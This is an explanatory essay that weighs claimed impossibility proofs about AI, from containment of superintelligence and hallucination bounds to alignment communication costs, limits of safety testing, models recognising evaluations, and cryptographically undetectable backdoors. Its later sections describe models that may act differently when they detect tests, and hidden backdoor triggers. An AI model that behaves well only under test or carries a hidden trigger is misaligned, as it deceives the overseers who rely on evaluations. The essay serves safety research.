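An agent can hold this information without having what most people would call a model. It could look up its first action in a table with an entry for each of the 100,000 test goals. The examiner would recover the same probabilities from this agent, although no part of it predicts anything. Such a table takes 100,000 bits, whereas 2,000 probabilities at 7 bits each take only 14,000, and a table for every possible goal would be impossibly large. An agent with limited memory and many goals is therefore more likely to store something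 compact and calculate its choices from it. This argument about how training works is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Interpretability researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing it inside the network and checking whether the network's actions change to match. They have found representations of the board inside networks that play board games. A representation of the current board is not a model of how moves change it, but such work can answer questions that selection theorems leave open. But researchers have to repeat it for each new network, whereas the examiner's questions are the same for every agent.

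The recovered model also describes the real world, which may differ from what the agent believes about it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a motorway as its destination. The drone is dangerous even if its goal is harmless, so its operators would want to see its map. Richens and colleagues show that the same questions recover an agent's own model, even a wrong one, if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. This result would help the drone's operators, but it assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

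### Finite, stationary and reversible worlds

A room with 300 lamps, each either on or off, has about 2 × 10^90 states. No examiner could ask about every transition, and no agent could store them all as a list. The proof still works for any single transition, so an examiner could ask about a few that matter. But each guarantee assumes that the agent performs well on goals that involve returning to exactly the same arrangement of lamps dozens of times, and nobody would normally train or test an agent on such goals.

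The assumption that every state is reachable from every other excludes irreversible events. An agent can't return to the state before a patient died, a company went bankrupt or a confidential email reached the wrong person. The examiner's questions require repeated attempts from the same state, so they don't apply to these transitions, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. An agent may well know how likely such events are, but proving that it does would require a different theorem.

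The probabilities must also stay the same, but they often change when the environment includes other people or programs, because these learn and respond to what the agent does. Yamin and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the rules differ between episodes, though not within one.

### Does a hard world limit a general agent?

Richens and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that if a general agent must have learned an accurate model of its world, training the agent is at least as hard as learning that model. How well agents can generalise, they write, "is ultimately bounded by their ability to learn how the world works". They expect this to restrict agents in environments too complex or unpredictable to model.

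The inference is sound for agents that meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose, for example, that a door opens only to codes that depend on one of the secret-key functions that no efficient learner can predict. No efficient agent can learn how the door behaves by watching it, so none can bet reliably on whether a new code will work. Randomness alone is not an obstacle. No agent can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but an agent can easily learn that it lands heads half the time and then bet on it as well as any other agent could.

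It is much less clear that the inference limits agents in practice. In the theorem, a general agent is one that does well at goals about every transition in the world, including transitions that no useful task involves. A surgical robot doesn't need to know how the hospital's lifts behave. An agent might fail at most of the theorem's goals and still be able to do everything people want it to do, or everything they fear it will do.

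The failure rate also compares the agent with an ideal one that knows all the probabilities, so a limit on how close an agent can come to that ideal doesn't prevent it from being better than people. In a market that nobody can model accurately, for example, every trader is far from the ideal, but a program that is slightly closer to it than its competitors can still take their money.

Finally, an agent can learn while it works. Richens and colleagues accept that agents in hard environments will need to do this, and that how fast they can interact with the environment will then limit them. That speed depends on the task. A program that tests software can run thousands of experiments in an hour, but one that studies the long-term effects of a drug may have to wait years for a single result.

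## Which claimed impossibility proofs about AI bind real systems?

The theorem about general agents is sound, but it limits real agents only if they have to meet its conditions. Many claimed impossibility proofs about AI have the same limitation. A valid proof can mislead people for decades if they don't examine its premises, as happened in quantum mechanics.

Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that hidden variables, quantities missing from the theory, determined each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden variables could reproduce the theory's predictions, and most physicists considered the question closed.

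Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule, but he also applied it to hidden variables, which would fix every result exactly, so each average would equal the result itself. In suitable units, an electron's spin along any direction is always +1 or −1. The sum of its spins along two perpendicular directions can also be measured, and quantum mechanics predicts that the result is always +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2). Two results of +1 or −1 can add up only to −2, 0 or 2, so no hidden variables can satisfy his assumption.

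The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that nothing justifies this premise. An experimenter can't measure both spins at once and add the results. Measuring the sum takes a different arrangement, with the magnet pointing halfway between the two directions, and its result need not equal the sum of what the other two arrangements would have given. Few physicists noticed her objection. David Bohm published a working theory of hidden variables in 1952, and John Bell raised Hermann's objection independently in 1966. Bell had also proved that hidden variables can match quantum mechanics only if distant events can influence each other instantly, which Bohm's theory allows. Bell's theorem does limit hidden variables, but much less than physicists had believed.

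### Five kinds of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results that they consider relevant to AI, and sort them into five classes by mechanism:

| Class | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A fixed set of rules has to settle an unlimited range of cases | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | The same data can fit opposite directions of cause and effect |
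| Induction | Limited experience fits many different rules | The no-free-lunch theorem |
| Trade-offs | Several goals can't all be met in full | No way of combining voters' rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions |
| Intractability | Finding the answer takes too much time or memory | The cryptographic limits on learning |

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy also note which results have proofs. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it, has no proof. The claim that AI is uncontrollable has a loosely stated proof, which holds "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some of the theorems are very specific or rest on unstated assumptions.

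They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. This leaves open how close a guarantee can come, and whether one particular system can have a full guarantee. The class of a result suggests which premises to check. A deductive limit usually covers all programs at once, so it may not hold for a program chosen because it is easy to analyse. A limit on induction depends on which rules the world might follow. A trade-off matters only if people need all the goals.

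### Containing a superintelligence

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this result in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence.

If a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people, it could also be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T ever stops, someone could write a new program that runs T in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then runs a harmful routine. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker's answer would show whether T stops. No program can determine this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

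To apply this theorem to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, including input as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Containment in this sense requires the checker that the theorem rules out, so they conclude that it is impossible.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. People can still prove that some particular programs are safe. Anyone who reads a program that prints the time and stops can verify that it does nothing else. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for a much larger program, showing that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

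Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would be too general for it. However, a system that can run any program may still have properties that are easy to prove. Suppose a box runs whatever program its owner puts in and sends out a single yes or no once an hour. An inspector can prove from the box's code that it never sends more than 24 bits a day, without predicting what any program inside it will do. The halting problem has no bearing on whether 24 bits a day could do harm, which depends on what people do with the answers.

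The definition of containment is also stricter than necessary for safety, because it requires that harmless programs always run. A cautious guard could block every program that it has not proved harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even approximate methods leave a small positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful, but a cautious guard's errors would all be harmless programs that it blocked.

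A guard also doesn't always have to predict harm to prevent it. In the proof, the harmful routine is an explicit instruction in the program. A guard could let T run for any length of time and stop the program if it reaches that instruction. This would prevent the harm without determining whether T ever stops.

Harmful actions in the real world aren't labelled as harmful. An email written to get a password from an employee looks much like any other email, and a guard may not recognise the harm until it is too late. The difficulty of recognising harm is a serious obstacle to containing a very capable AI, and it would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

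Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Again, the theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but we can still give a particular machine hard problems and see whether it solves them.

### The Ingenia theorem

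In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Their theorem is named after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer working under ideal conditions. She can sample situations paired with how people behave in them. From these samples she has to find a program, below a certain length, that acts in a human-like way slightly more often than by chance.

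The proof assumes that Dr Ingenia has an efficient method for this and uses it to solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver is given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is told that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to decide which is true. Dr Ingenia's method would make this easy, because the solver could run it on the examples and test whether the resulting program beats guessing. But an earlier proof shows that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method can't exist.

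Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the step that applies her method to the strings. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on examples of human behaviour, which are highly structured. A person's moves in a chess game, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Such a method could succeed on examples of human behaviour and fail on the strings, so no contradiction arises.

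Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. The mathematics would be the same if photographs and their labels replaced situations and behaviour. Yet neural networks have classified these photographs successfully for years. The proof would even rule out learning whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, a task that a few lines of code can perform.

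Beating chance is a very low standard when the data have structure. Suppose the situation is an unfinished English sentence, the behaviour is the next word, and there are 50,000 words to choose from. Guessing at random is right 0.002 per cent of the time, while always answering "the" is right several per cent of the time. Anyone who applies the theorem to human behaviour has to explain why such a crude program can do what is infeasible according to the theorem. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the situations, so success at one size doesn't refute it. But the program's success does show that human behaviour is very unlike the patterns that make the general problem hard.

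A corrected proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some kinds of rule more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same small features in every part of an image. This suits photographs, so the networks learn from them much faster than a method without this bias would. Even if searching through all possible programs takes too long, a method with a suitable bias may not.

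Some human behaviour cannot be learned from examples. For instance, a person with pen and paper can encrypt messages using a secret key, and no efficient learner could predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that such cases would support any interesting form of the theorem. The task may become easy if the training data include the person's intermediate steps, and it is unnatural if the data leave out the key. Another person without the key would also fail, so an AI could fail and still be human-like.

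Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring her method to work on arbitrary data. His objection means the theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can build human-like AI by learning, but it doesn't prove that anyone can.

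### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported as fact. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate. They treated the truth as a computable function that gives the correct answer to every possible question, and counted any other answer as a hallucination.

The proof lists all possible models and then defines the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. The correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. A slightly more careful construction makes every model wrong infinitely often. The same method produces, for any given predictor, a sequence that it fails to predict.

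The proof shows that no model can be right in every world that someone could imagine. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the capital of France, because that fact doesn't depend on what models answer. The definition of hallucination also includes "I don't know", since it differs from the correct answer, so a person who honestly admits not knowing something would count as hallucinating.

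Being wrong infinitely often can also be harmless in practice. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on without end. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly fails on infinitely many, but fewer than one user in a million will ask any of those. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) cites a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough.

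In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result that is more informative about real models. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements turn up in real text. As Karpowicz summarises the result, a calibrated model must hallucinate about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate no lower than the fraction of those facts that appeared exactly once in its training data.

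Suppose the training data mention birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20 per cent of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. To match that text, the model must also produce new birthdays about 20 per cent of the time. It has no information about them, so nearly all will be wrong.

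The bound depends on the model imitating the text. A model that repeats only birthdays it has seen never invents one, but it isn't calibrated in this sense, because real text contains birthdays that the model never mentions. Developers can train a model to answer questions this way, or to say that it doesn't know.

In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors proved that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid, apart from some correction terms. But they added that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

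They also gave a reason why models guess instead. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess that is right half the time gains half a point on average. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a guess that is right half the time loses 4 points on average. Guessing then gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

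Admitting ignorance takes some memory. A system that always recognises the items it has stored, and mistakes at most 1 per cent of unfamiliar items for stored ones, needs at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per item. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so a model that has to recognise whose birthdays it knows needs nearly twice as much memory as one that may answer anything when it doesn't know. This extra memory is significant but feasible to provide. No theorem shows that a model with too little memory to store every fact must make up the missing answers.

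Karpowicz's own theorem concerns how a model combines the knowledge of its components. Suppose a model has information that two countries held trade talks, but none about how the talks ended. It can invent an outcome, refuse to answer, or report the talks and mark the result as unknown. Karpowicz proves that when all the components compete over a fact they share, no way of combining them can always meet four conditions at once: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best possible answer.

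Despite the paper's title, this result is conditional, and Karpowicz states that it doesn't prove any particular answer false. It shows that the combined answer can carry more confidence than the components supplied, by an amount that depends on how the model is divided into components. This extra confidence is often correct. If three independent sensors, each right 90 per cent of the time, all report heads, the chance of heads is 99.9 per cent, which is higher than any single sensor could justify.

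### Do safe policies have to be common?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to give five independent proofs that highly capable AI can't be made safe. The central one is meant to show that safe policies are extremely rare. A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and a neural network's parameters determine its policy.

One version of the argument counts policies. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, so there are 2^1,024 ways to answer yes or no to every input. If only one of these policies is safe, a policy picked at random will almost certainly be unsafe. Another version concerns parameters. Yao argues that the safe settings have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all settings, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Finding a safe setting for a network with a million parameters would then take about 2^1,000,000 samples, far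 more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

But engineers train networks by repeatedly measuring the error of the current setting and working out which small change would reduce it, not by sampling settings at random. Suppose that each of a million parameters has one correct value and that the error is the sum of the squared distances from these values. The correct setting is a single point, so it has measure zero and random sampling will never find it. Training can halve every distance at each step, however many parameters there are, so after 20 steps every parameter is about a million times closer to its correct value.

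Yao also argues that a typical path through the space will miss such a thin target. This is true of a path drawn without regard to the target, but training moves down the slope of an error measure that is lowest at the target. Real networks have far more complicated errors than this example, and training may settle on a setting that scores well without being safe. Whether it does depends on what the error measures and which examples the developers use. It can't be inferred from the rarity of safe policies, since almost all policies also play chess badly, yet networks can learn to play it well.

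The premise that only one policy is safe is also far too strict, because most inputs allow many harmless answers. If only 20 of the 1,024 inputs are dangerous and any answer to the others is safe, one policy in 1,048,576 is safe instead of one in 2^1,024.

The claim about measure zero is also false in general. A tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, subtracts a threshold and does something harmful if the total is positive. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 10, the total never exceeds −8. If all three parameters change by up to 1 in either direction, the total still never exceeds −5. The safe settings therefore include a cube with sides of length 2, so their measure is at least 8.

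Yao's proof goes wrong in asserting that a tiny change in the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. A network with a safety margin stays safe under small enough changes. The paper's own simulation doesn't fit the claim either. Yao generated 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent, so random search would find about one every 270 attempts.

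Yao's argument about learning assumes that safe policies have measure zero, so it fails along with that claim. The argument about verification is sounder. Yao proves that deciding whether an arbitrary policy is safe for every input is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true in every case, for which nobody knows a fast general method. But this result concerns the hardest policies, and developers could choose a policy that is easier to check. Yao replies that the worst case matters for advanced AI because a capable system with bad goals will search for the inputs where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want strong guarantees, but it isn't evidence that the policy in question is one that nobody can verify.

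The five proofs rest on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but Yao argues that to teach a rule safely they would need examples of every case it covers. Learning from examples is useful because it doesn't need every case. If the true rule comes from a limited class, a learner can reach a low error rate on new inputs after a limited number of examples. It can't reach exactly zero error this way, so the paradox is a problem for anyone who requires perfection.

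### How many bits does agreement take?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, as a communication problem. Several agents, human and AI, start with different beliefs about a set of tasks, each with an objective that scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for every task differ by at most ε.

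For M tasks and N agents, Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M N² log(1/ε).

This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and want to cooperate. The logarithm appears because more precise agreement requires longer messages. For example, stating a number between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth takes about 10 bits.

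For one person and one AI system, the bound is modest unless there are a great many tasks. With an accuracy of a thousandth, the formula gives 10 × 4 × 10, or 400 bits, for 10 tasks, and 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, for a million tasks. Both figures must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound is proportional to the number of tasks, so it grows exponentially only if the number of tasks does. Nayebi's example of this has about as many separate objectives as states of the world. Even the room with 300 lamps has far too many states for anyone to discuss a separate objective for each.

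A stronger bound applies to agents that first work out shared starting beliefs by a particular method, and whose beliefs shift only gradually with each bit. The number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. Here one task is enough to make the cost enormous if it has as many states as the room with the lamps. But the factor ν matters just as much. If the agents start with the same beliefs, ν is zero and the term with D disappears. An AI system trained on human writing starts with many beliefs that people share, although nobody has measured ν for a real person and a real model.

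These are worst-case bounds. Some objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but others require far less. For example, two agents could agree about every state of the lamps in a few words if the objective is to have as few lamps on as possible. Nayebi accepts that agents can escape the bounds by exploiting such structure, and recommends that developers choose a small set of values on which people can agree. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against writing down a separate value for every situation, which few people have proposed, but a much weaker one against teaching a system general principles.

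Limited computing power makes agreement harder. Nayebi calculates an upper bound for one procedure, used by two agents who already share their starting beliefs and only need to agree on one task to within half the full scale. The bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. It doesn't show that every procedure takes that long.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for procedures in which agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If the beliefs differ by ν, the agents need at least about 1/ν samples to notice. A disagreement about an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion samples to find. Nayebi makes the event rarer still to obtain a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of states.

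Such a rare event hardly affects an average score between 0 and 1, so this disagreement matters only if people care about the event itself, as they would with a catastrophe. Agents that can ask about the event directly don't have to wait for it to turn up in a sample. Nayebi recommends this kind of approach, in which developers concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering all of them equally.

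Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large worlds. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. The bounds show that limited sampling will leave some rare states unexamined. To exploit those states, a system must also reach them and gain by behaving badly there, which depends on how developers train and use it.

### Is lasting control like perpetual motion?

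The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, argue that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe indefinitely. They define AGI as machinery that can do most human work, maintain itself, produce its own parts and go on learning. They compare the hope of keeping it safe to that of building a perpetual motion machine.

Their argument starts from physical needs. People depend on food, water and a mild climate, whereas chips and robots can work in conditions that would kill us. As the machinery learns and replaces its parts, the versions that best maintain and multiply themselves will become more common, whatever the designers intended. Over time they will change their surroundings to suit hardware instead of living bodies. To prevent this, some mechanism would have to keep detecting and correcting the harmful effects for ever, even as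 the machinery grew more complex.

No one has stated a theorem that leads from these premises to impossibility. Ashby's law of requisite variety looks like the best candidate, because it requires a regulator to have enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. But the number it needs depends on how exact the regulation has to be. Holding the 32-position dial in one position takes 32 responses, while keeping it anywhere in the lower half takes only two (leaving it alone or turning it by 16). Keeping people alive also allows a wide range of acceptable outcomes, though nobody knows how wide.

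The data-rate theorem also applies to indefinite control, but a controller that receives information faster than the critical rate can keep a linear system stable for as long as it runs. If the system becomes more unstable, the controller needs information faster, which may be hard to provide but isn't logically impossible. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid lasting control either, because a controller can draw energy from outside, just as a refrigerator stays cold for as long as someone supplies electricity and repairs it.

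Another defence of the claim is that any risk becomes a certainty if it continues for long enough, but this is false if the risk falls fast enough. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. If the risk is instead 1 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, so permanent safety is possible in principle.

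In the 1950s, von Neumann showed how engineers can build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Suppose three controllers decide by majority vote, and each fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority then fails only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and adding more controllers lowers that rate further. This works only if the failures are independent and the mechanism that counts the votes is reliable enough. Three copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake, and a capable adversary could attack all of them together.

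Critics have objected that Landry and Ellen's argument would apply equally to humanity, which also keeps learning and has no outside controller. Ellen answers that people share their bodily needs with other living things and would die if they ruined the conditions for life, while machines would not. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument, unlike Carnot's limit, depend on facts about what machines need.

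Other critics suggest that powerful machines might protect people out of self-interest. A machine that can't be sure of staying among the strongest has reason to support rules that protect every individual regardless of ability, and such rules could cover humans. Ellen doubts that the rules would last, because machines would attend to their own needs first and a small group that ignored the rules could destroy us. Some people hope to merge with machines instead, but he expects competition to eliminate the human parts because they would be slower and weaker.

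These are predictions about evolution and economics, and Ellen may be right about them. They are a reason to worry about self-sustaining machinery even if control is possible in principle. Desaguliers's argument against gravity-driven wheels covered every path the weights could take. A comparable proof about AGI would have to show that the yearly risk can't fall below some fixed level, no matter what the machines are like or how people try to control them.

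## What can testing not establish?

No one has proved either that advanced AI can't be controlled or that any large model is safe, so developers rely mainly on tests when they decide whether to release a model. The number of tests limits what a clean test record can establish, regardless of how the system works.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n passes can reject any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

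(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 95 per cent confidence, so a tester who always uses it will set the limit too low at most one time in 20.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. At that usage, a system that fails 100 times a day would pass all 10,000 tests 37 per cent of the time. A tester needs 3 million tests without a failure to show that the system fails less than once a day.

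Better analysis of the same record cannot remove this limit. A system that fails 300 times a day will still pass all 10,000 tests one time in 20, and its record is then identical to a perfect system's.

### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Critical systems on airliners are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

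In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

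Programmers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no earlier opinion about a program should conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. They calculated the chance of a further t hours without one as

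t₀/(t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. To have a 50 per cent chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

Anyone who wants more confidence than this needs other evidence, such as the developer's past success. But that evidence is usually weak too. If a method has produced eight satisfactory systems out of eight and nothing else is known about it, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90 per cent chance of being satisfactory.

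Language models are easier to test than aircraft, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. A billion test prompts would be expensive but possible. A person or program must judge the billion answers, and if the judge overlooks half of all failures, the limit on the failure rate doubles. The count must also restart when the system changes, and retraining a neural network can change billions of parameters at once. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hasn't.

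The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Each assumption can easily be false for a learned system.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

Suppose a model always fails on requests in a certain language. Such requests make up one in 100,000 test prompts but one in 1,000 real ones. A set of 10,000 tests will contain none of them 90 per cent of the time, so the model will probably pass. At a million uses a day, it will fail 1,000 times a day, over three times the limit the tester calculated.

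Even conventional software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability measurement from one site into a measurement for another. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, so its users' prompts can differ from its testers' prompts in many more ways. Some users also look for prompts that the developers did not think of. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often models give extreme responses, such as excessively long ones, and found that the estimates depended strongly on where the prompts came from.

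### Are the tests independent?

Test sets often contain many versions of the same question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, uses 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. If a model passed every one, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.04 per cent. But if the model treats all paraphrases of a request alike, there are only 309 independent trials, and the limit is 1 per cent.

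Failures in use can also be connected. When one user finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, thousands of others can reuse it, and it will probably work on every copy of the model.

A majority vote among controllers is much more reliable than a single controller only if the controllers fail independently. Engineers have tried to achieve independence by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which the gain was much smaller than full independence would give, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. Butler and Finelli add that no practical experiment could establish independence at the level aircraft need. Independence is also a concern when one language model monitors another, since both have usually learned from much of the same text.

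### Does the system behave the same way when tested?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software, but a learned system might acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

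Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real task or assessed the model. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the transcript's score. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

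The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model tested scored best in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Needham and colleagues (2025) earlier reported scores of up to 0.83 with different transcripts, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in that study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

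Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real use depended on which model had written the transcript. All the judges tended to regard text written by Claude models as more like real use, so a score partly reflects writing style. The questions also measure what a model can recognise when asked, not what it notices unprompted.

Making tests more realistic may help, but only to a limited extent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models still estimated a 15 to 55 per cent probability that they were being tested when their instructions said they were in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason why some tests may always be recognisable. The most serious risks concern situations in which nobody yet uses AI models, so a model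 placed in one has good reason to suspect a test.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that strengthened or weakened this awareness. In some, the intervention changed how safely the model behaved, although the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. Another study found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

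If a model can recognise tests, the limit given by the rule of three could rise sharply. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in all of those. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the limit rises from 300 failures a day to 3,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on its failures in normal use.

Testers can't make this correction for a real model because they don't know which tests it recognised. Many developers count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but Donnelly and colleagues cite AI Security Institute figures showing that this can be misleading. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for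 Opus 4.6.

### A backdoor that no tester can find

A bank might pay an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest company could hide a backdoor in the model. Anyone with a secret key could then get whichever decision they wanted by slightly changing any application. Without the key, no efficient tester would find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, even if the tester could query both.

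The theorem applies to classifiers of any design. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who succeeded would have broken the cryptography, as would a learner that predicted a pseudorandom function.

The bank's tests could still accurately estimate how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary applications, because these almost never trigger the backdoor. But the rule of three only bounds the rate of failures that happen by chance. Here someone with the key chooses when the model fails, and passing more tests doesn't make them less likely to use it.

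Goldwasser and colleagues also draw a conclusion about robustness, a classifier's ability to give the same answer when someone slightly alters its input. Even if someone invented a training method that always produced robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could instead return a classifier that a small change can fool on every input, and no efficient test would distinguish it from the robust version.

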